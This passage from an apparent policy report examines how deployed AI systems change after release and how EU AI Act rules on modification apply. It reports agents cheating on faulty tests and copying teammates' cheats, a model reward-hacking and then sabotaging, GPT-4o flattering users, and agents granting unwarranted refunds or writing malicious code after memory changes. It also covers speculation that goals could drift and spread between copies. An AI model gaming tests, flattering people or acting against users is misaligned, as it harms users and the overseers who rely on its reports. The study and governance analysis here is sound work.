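In a self-updating system, a standing process changes the system based on how it is used, without a person deciding what each change will be. Composer does not clearly fit this definition, because Cursor runs tests before every release. Its weights stay fixed between releases, much as they would in an ordinary product.

The tests give Cursor some control. Its employees choose what to test and how bad a result must be to stop a release, and they can redesign the reward, as they did twice. But a new version can pass the tests without anyone knowing what the training changed. Nobody at Cursor decided that Composer should break its own tool calls. Even if an employee approves every release, they do so based on test scores and do not choose the new behaviour. Composer therefore counts as self-updating under this loop, though the tests are a safeguard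 that a system learning after every message would not have.

The safeguard's effectiveness depends partly on which versions Cursor compares. Suppose each update lowers the share of Composer's answers that are secure by 0.05 percentage points. A test suite would struggle to distinguish that from chance. At one update every five hours, the share would fall by about 7 points over a month's 144 updates. If Cursor compared each version only with the previous one, every update could pass. Comparing each version with the one from a month earlier would reveal the decline.

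Composer's classification under the scheme of Pacchiardi and colleagues is also debatable. Cursor changes one central model in response to experience, which fits parameter-based learning. But it also issues new versions, which the scheme excludes from continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues had in mind occasional releases that a company decides on, and a loop that can release a model every five hours is closer to the autonomous process they describe.

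SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that SpaceX's AI unit had released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, in July. On 30 November, Cursor became Grok Build. It kept the software that connects the model to its tools, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but it is unclear whether the training loop is still running.

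### Which models learn in their weights in late 2026?

No leading general-purpose assistant appears to change its weights through everyday use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models and was still some way off. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues described changes to weights after release as a subject of research, while in-context learning and memory were already in wide use. The best-known products still used storage-based methods in November. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. However, developers publish so little about retraining that an outsider could easily miss a central loop like Cursor's in another product.

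Composer is the nearest exception, but it is a specialised product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started with a strong general-purpose model and trained it further for coding. This specialisation may not be a coincidence. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that the cost of continual learning grows with the generality of a model, so systems that keep learning will be specialised. Coding also gives unusually quick feedback. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may not know for years whether it was good.

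Other companies are selling the same idea to businesses. Noeri, which announced $110 million in funding in November, offers specialised AI systems that improve from their own traffic. Its website, *The plural of intelligence*, describes improvements to skills, tools and coordination between parts of the system, which need not change the weights.

A model trained in January does not know a software library released in March. Memory can supply notes about it, but they have to fit into the context window along with everything else. Baseten points out that the working memory a model needs grows in proportion to the context, until it takes up more space than the weights. Learning in the weights avoids that growth but is still much less dependable. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, a model trained with the best method correctly answered fewer than half the questions about earlier facts.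 When the researchers put the fact into the prompt instead, the model scored 91%, although the marking was more lenient.

Some researchers think these difficulties will soon be overcome. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously, and he calls the forgetting problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a LessWrong post, also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. O'Neill and colleagues tested a promising fix, a penalty that discourages successive updates from using the same internal directions. The penalty reduced the overlap between updates but did not clearly help the model remember more.

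The engineering for updating a model during use is further along than the learning itself. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, built a server that updates a user's adapter immediately after answering. The usual method is to have a separate training program process the conversation again from a text record. Derehag's server instead keeps the intermediate results from producing the answer and uses them to adjust the adapter. With a small model, six 64-token answers and their updates took 77 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for the usual method, and the updated adapters were identical. The server's peak memory use rose from about 3 to 16 gibibytes, which would limit how many people it could serve. Derehag did not test whether the updates taught the model anything useful.

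In the faster method, the server wrote no training log and did not save a copy of the adapter after each update. A company could keep such records, as Derehag notes, but would lose some of the time saved. Without them, no investigator could later reconstruct the adapter that produced a particular harmful answer.

Checking the product file may not reveal a change either. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents language models that update their own weights in sequence while the file the developer ships stays the same. An inspector could confirm that a customer's file exactly matches the tested one even though the running model no longer behaves as it did in the test.

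## How far has the behaviour of deployed systems moved?

The direct way to check whether a system still behaves as it did in testing is to ask it the same questions at different times, because comparing files cannot settle this. Researchers have done this with commercial chatbots since 2023, mostly measuring the effects of changes made by vendors. For systems that learn from their own experience, nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories.

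### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI kept the March and June versions available to programmers, so the researchers could give the same tasks to both. The table shows GPT-4's results as percentages.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
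| Telling prime from composite numbers, correct | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range, correct | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| US medical exam, correct | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches, exact answer | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52 | 10 |
| Code that passed after removal of formatting marks | 52 | 70 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21 | 5 |
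| The same questions inside a known jailbreak, answered | 78 | 31 |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |

GPT-4 became worse at some tasks, better at others, and more resistant to misuse. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. For instance, its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 50% to 76%.

Much of this was a change in how GPT-4 wrote its answers. The prompt for the prime-number questions told the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its steps and averaged 638 characters per answer, but in June it averaged about four, often writing just "No". The June version also put formatting marks around its code, so a program that expected bare code rejected it. Even the large gain on Wikipedia questions partly reflects format. In at least one case, GPT-4 had found the right answer in March but written it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

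In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that none of this showed a loss of ability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version did the arithmetic. The March version listed the divisors to check and then skipped the divisions.

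Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the table shows the scores on this larger set. A model that always guessed "prime" would get only 50% on it, so the 84% seems to contradict the objection. The choice of composites probably explains the high score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor (more than half are even). In March, GPT-4 could have recognised these easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest, but by June it called almost every number composite.

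The dispute matters for governance because it affects how long a test result stays useful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models acquire their abilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while companies regularly adjust the models' behaviour by fine-tuning. If so, a test for dangerous knowledge should stay valid much longer than a test of refusals. This argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because reinforcement learning now adds much ability after pretraining, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 showed. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that a change in behaviour can do as much practical damage as a lost ability, since either may stop a business's software from working.

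### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failed update is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one updated model. This update included changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among them a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

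OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 0.3 as much as the main reward, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.92 to 0.77. If they count equally, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.2, and training makes flattery more likely.

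The updated model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models required them to avoid it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results from the standard tests and the A/B test, and released the model.

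The GPT‑4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

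By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

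Cursor's developers argued that real users expose a model's bad behaviour by complaining about it. In this case, users' approval helped cause the problem and also made the A/B test results misleading. Complaints did arrive within days, but from a far larger group than the one in the test.

### Silent changes and steady behaviour

Other updates have made models safer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which another AI model played a user sliding into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour (such as reinforcing delusions or escalating the drama) as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user almost once per turn.

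The researchers also compared their October 2025 results with those the benchmark's creator published in August. Both tests used GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API), under the same model name. In August, GPT-5's bad behaviour outweighed its good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a product can change this much under one name. That goes too far, because GPT-4o behaved much the same in both months, so its August results were still informative in October. But a buyer could not tell from the model names which results were out of date.

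Chatbots seem fairly stable on most questions on most days. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Among other tasks, each scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. After 25 days, the difference was only 0.46 to 0.62 points for four of the five, and part of the increase probably came from reshuffling the list each day. Chatbots from different companies differed more on the same day, by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

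The fifth configuration, from the French company Mistral, changed abruptly on 27 September, when the company moved the account to a new version of its product. The configuration's average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, its comments became about three times as long, and its scores became milder. The main visible sign of the switch was a renamed menu option.

Vasilyev found two more such episodes. On six days, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data and also judged the reforms differently, as if another model were running under its name. Claude Opus 5 was much more neutral on five days in mid-September. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14% of the actions a score of zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on that date, and the older model went back to normal. The cause is unknown, and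 Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed.

All of these changes were sudden, not gradual drift, and two of them reversed. Someone who tested Opus 5 only at the beginning and end of the month would have found nothing unusual.

### New instructions for the same model

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour within hours by editing its instructions. In 2025, such edits to xAI's Grok did so much damage that the company had to explain itself twice.

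On 14 May, Grok's account on X began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that early that morning someone had altered the reply bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to review every change and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

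On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Observers pointed to a recent line in the published prompt instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed the line, but blamed an update to code that ran before the model. The update, which was active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok echoed extremist users. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

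If that is right, an auditor who compared Grok's weights before and after the update would have found no difference. The compute threshold and any rule based on retraining would not have covered the change either. However, a bad instruction is much easier to reverse than bad training, and editing instructions can also repair faults, as OpenAI's emergency edit for GPT-4o shows.

The results of Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that much of a model's behaviour depends on what surrounds it. GPT-4o behaved badly almost twice as much through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, and it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in the interface. If the underlying model was the same, as the researchers assume from OpenAI's documentation, the difference would come from instructions, filters or other parts of the product.

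### Side effects of training

Training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It hardly appeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a lesson, which suggests that the model had learned something about bad intentions as well as about bad code.

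The strength of the effect depends on the model and the training data. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the follow-up studies. In one, Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07% without the training. The rate doubled when the questions asked for answers in a structured data format. Qwen 2.5 models were fairly resistant to insecure code, but another team made one misaligned by training it on bad medical advice.

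In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary development by studying a model that had learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments, much as Composer learned to make broken tool calls. The model then showed misalignment in six evaluations, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat prompts made its behaviour in chat look good, but the misalignment persisted when it acted as an agent.

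Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when the training data contains no harmful examples. In an experiment published in 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and tests of how well it handles customer service would not reveal this.

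Kaplan's own experiment shows that such a change can stay hidden. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, moved steadily towards misaligned behaviour as the share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and changed visibly only at 90%. But when Kaplan switched off reasoning in the same fine-tuned Qwen models, misaligned behaviour rose steadily with the harmful share, as it had in Llama. Qwen's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so the answers did not appear to be masking misaligned reasoning. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, which could expose a change that happened months earlier.

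The clearest side effect in a widely used product was harmless. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the behaviour to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

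During training, OpenAI rewarded answers for sounding suitably nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same task that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also trained later models on answers written by earlier ones, which reinforced the habit.

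OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy setting. The company resorted to instructing Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them. Goblins were easy to spot because the word can be counted. If the reward had favoured slightly overconfident medical advice, which has no telltale word, the company might have taken much longer to find the cause.

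### Agents that revise themselves

In the cases so far, people changed the weights or the instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that alter themselves as they work, by revising their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

All the tested models that changed their weights by training on tasks they had set themselves became less safe. The decline was gradual over the training steps and occurred even when the data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent trained to operate computers avoided phishing sites before training but clicked on them afterwards.

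Memory had a large effect on behaviour without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from its earlier work and read them before new tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another test, Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past actions and the ratings they had earned. A customer service agent whose records show that refunds usually lead to high ratings, for example, may offer refunds to customers who never asked for one. The seven models tested included leading ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several of them acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the models did so. But the researchers wrote the records themselves, so the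 test shows how agents respond to misleading experience, not how often they acquire it.

In one simulation, an agent built up its own memory over 100 conversations. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then deteriorated suddenly. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and drawn the wrong lesson. A tester who checks periodically would see a decline from self-training coming, but could miss one caused by memory, because a single conversation soon after a check can be enough to cause it.

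In the workflow test, a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's coding work and settled on producing three solutions and picking one. The refusal rate for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after this seemingly harmless change. When some of the three solutions were harmful, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed one, which was often the most dangerous.

The results on tools are weaker evidence of change over time. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The researchers did not compare them with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so some of the unsafe behaviour may not have come from reuse.

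Simple precautions helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up bad habits from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of a released model with fixed weights. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests. Agents could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat by making their code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

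Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied the same cheat less often when it was labelled less favourably. When the file noted that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. They may have done so because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test.

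Other models behaved differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends on the task as well as on an agent's neighbours.

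Whether the habit lasts matters most for governance. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the scheme of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the effect was therefore in-context learning, and very little of it passed into storage. An operator could remove most of it by starting a new session and clearing the team's shared file.

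### Predictions about changing goals

These experiments measured behaviour, which is weaker evidence of a model's goals than it may seem. An agent that copies a cheat only while it can see an example has probably not acquired a lasting goal of cheating. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about systems that keep learning after release, predicts that goals could change as well and proposes three ways this might happen.

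One of the three predictions is that developers lose control over what a model learns from. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the model would learn from whatever makes it successful in its job. The essay compares this with how work changes people. Employees paid by the billable hour may become less honest about their time, and negotiators may become more manipulative. This prediction has the most support of the three. GPT-4o learned flattery from user ratings, Composer learned tricks from its customers' reactions, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects.

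An agent might also reason its way to new goals. A philosopher, for example, might start with ordinary moral intuitions, decide that they are all really about welfare, and end up a utilitarian with some surprising conclusions. An AI system might begin such reflection when its instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless conflict, or when human preferences are unclear. A frozen chatbot loses its conclusions when the session ends, but an agent with memory could keep them and build on them. One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth having. The essay argues that planning already involves questioning smaller goals and that this habit could extend to larger ones, but it acknowledges that other researchers disagree. None of the experiments above showed a change of this kind.

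The remaining prediction is that goals could spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memory or shared weight updates. Values that favour long-term influence would have an advantage, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Vaid's results show that behaviour can spread through a shared record even if the cheating agents don't want it to. It made no difference when the planted cheater also recommended its method in the team chat. Readable memory is usually the safer design, but it has a drawback here because an agent can copy a text file to another system much more easily than it can copy its weights.

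All three predictions depend on how much a system can change and whether people can read what it has learned. According to the essay, the risks are much more severe when updates are unlimited and opaque, but companies are somewhat unlikely to offer such agents to the public. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the goblins and emergent misalignment only as analogues from one-off training, which make similar failures plausible in systems that keep learning.

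Continual learning could also make systems safer. An agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest, and a monitor could read its notes as well as its current reasoning. A developer could also correct a fault soon after it appears, instead of waiting for the next version, though it is uncertain how well this would work. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models a short course of safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

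## When does a changed model count as a new one?

OpenAI changed GPT-4o and xAI changed Grok after release, and users noticed within days. Any new legal duties depend on whether the changed product still counts in law as the one the company assessed. EU law has one test for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, while US state laws leave much of the decision to developers.

### Substantial modification

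For high-risk systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring tools, the AI Act uses the term "substantial modification". Article 3(23), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers changes made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Such a change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

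The requirements include data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A change has to affect compliance but need not end it, so even an improvement in accuracy might count. One of the Act's recitals gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new and requires another conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. But as CERRE notes, the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, lets companies keep earlier tests and documents for anything the change did not affect. The provider of a recruitment tool also carries out the assessment itself, so it judges both whether its own change is substantial and whether the changed tool complies.

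For some other systems, an outside body issues a certificate that expires after at most four or five years, which forces a reassessment even if nobody has reported a modification. A recruitment tool that its maker assessed has no such certificate, so no expiry date forces a reassessment.

### The recruitment tool

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a fixed profile of skills. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges from candidates' videos how well they would fit the job.

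CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification. Recruitment and promotion are separate entries in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the vendor did not test the tool on the new data or with the video feature. CERRE then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify.

**Wider use.** The retailer might start using the tool for all its vacancies, to rank accountants as well as shop assistants. The software and data stay the same, and the purpose is still recruitment. CERRE finds the law ambiguous here, but the Act defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" given in the provider's instructions and sales material. Ranking accountants therefore looks like a new purpose if the vendor's instructions specify entry-level retail jobs, but probably not if they only mention recruitment.

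The retailer might regularly retrain the tool on the past twelve months of applications. This is routine maintenance, but it can change how accurately the tool rates different demographic groups. The Act exempts continued learning that the provider planned for in its original assessment. For retraining without such a plan, the Act gives no figure for how large a shift must be before it affects compliance.

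**Altered scoring weights.** The vendor's settings page lets the retailer change how much each criterion counts and lower the score needed for the shortlist. Suppose the tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women with the original settings. The retailer then gives more weight to unbroken employment, and the tool shortlists 40 men and 26 women. The tool now disadvantages women much more, although nobody has changed the code or retrained anything. The vendor could argue that it foresaw the change because it built the settings page. That argument is convincing only if its assessment covered the range of settings customers can choose.

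The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version that makes the tool's predictions significantly more or less accurate. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so this seems to be a substantial modification unless the original assessment allowed for it. A vendor that relies on another company's model may not always know about such a replacement, and would have to test the model regularly to notice. Vasilyev's tests showed that a chatbot can behave like a different model for days under an unchanged name.

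In all four cases, much depends on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment. CERRE points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice about how broadly to define the scope. A vendor that defines it broadly will need fewer new assessments later but has more to prove at the start.

A system can also behave differently even if nobody has changed it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second program uses these scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the alarm program may become less reliable. The recalibration may not count as a substantial modification of the first program, and the alarm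 program has not changed, but the hospital's patients face a new risk.

CERRE recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not count, grouped by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or human oversight arrangements. CERRE's list of relevant changes includes new system prompts and reconfigured filters, so it would cover edits like those that misdirected Grok if the system were high-risk.

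CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Without such checks, a provider could change a tool completely in steps that each look like maintenance. CERRE presents the checks only as an option because they would add to companies' compliance costs.

### Duties that have not started

These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

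Systems released before those dates are generally exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", according to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Under Recital 177 of the Act, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That test is harder to apply to an older system because its provider may never have carried out the conformity assessment that would show which changes the provider had planned. For example, a recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps learning from its users might rank candidates very differently by 2029, but its vendor could argue that it had always planned for the tool to learn.

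The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline (European Commission, *Article 96*). In December 2025, the Commission announced a series of guidelines for the following year (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*). The list in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes one on modification. The Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but it does not appear to have published even a draft on modification by early December 2026. Companies that build products on general-purpose models therefore still must work with a definition that *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu)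 describes as vague.

### The one-third rule

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose and no assessed version to compare them with, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a different test, which depends on who makes the change.

A model remains the same model when its original provider keeps developing it. Its lifecycle begins with the main pretraining run and includes all the provider's later work on it, including fine-tuning after release. An earlier draft of the guidelines had allowed a provider's own changes to create a new model, but the final version rules this out, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering would therefore not have created a new model under these guidelines, however differently it behaved. After such an update, the provider must still keep its documentation current and, if the model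 poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it causes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*. Even then, the new provider has to document only its changes and the new training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the heavier duties apply.

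The rule is easy to apply to a single large training run but much harder to apply to a system that keeps changing. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and updates it every five hours, using 10²⁰ operations each time. One third of the original compute is 10²⁴ operations, so the company needs

10²⁴ / 10²⁰ = 10,000 updates

to reach the line. At five hours each, that takes 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years. Customers would probably have stopped using the model by then.

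Even this assumes that the updates count together, which the guidelines don't specify, according to Orrick. The firm advises companies to keep a running total, because the guidelines emphasise responsibility over a model's whole life and the Act counts training compute cumulatively. If updates counted separately, each would be 10,000 times too small, and the company would never become a provider.

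A much lower threshold applies if a company does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it. Freshfields explains that the threshold is then one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. If the model in the example did not pose systemic risk, the same updates would reach the lower threshold after 334 rounds, or about ten weeks. The company could therefore become a provider more than five years earlier if it lacked this information about the original training run.

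Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes behaviour. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give hostile answers to unrelated questions by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on that many examples, at 500 tokens each, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token. If the developer originally trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, one third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, more than a million times as much.

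In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, and it may change its approach. The one-third figure is also only an indicator. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant. In principle, it could treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. But a company that has stayed far below one third has little reason to expect this, especially since the FAQ presents the figure almost as a fixed rule.

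### Is Composer a new model?

Cursor's coding agent Composer is a good test of the rule because Cursor built it on another company's model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and 2.5 are both based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Cursor has not published a full account of the compute. But in March 2026 Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 had come from the base model. If so, Cursor added about three times the original compute, or about nine times the rule's threshold of one third. Even if the Commission counted only an eighth of Cursor's additional training, the counted amount would still be above the threshold.

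Composer 2 would therefore count as significantly changed. Cursor could reply that a coding agent is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. That argument seems weak, because the Commission treats code as a kind of text and Composer started as a general model. Cursor would probably have become a provider when it first offered Composer 2 in the EU.

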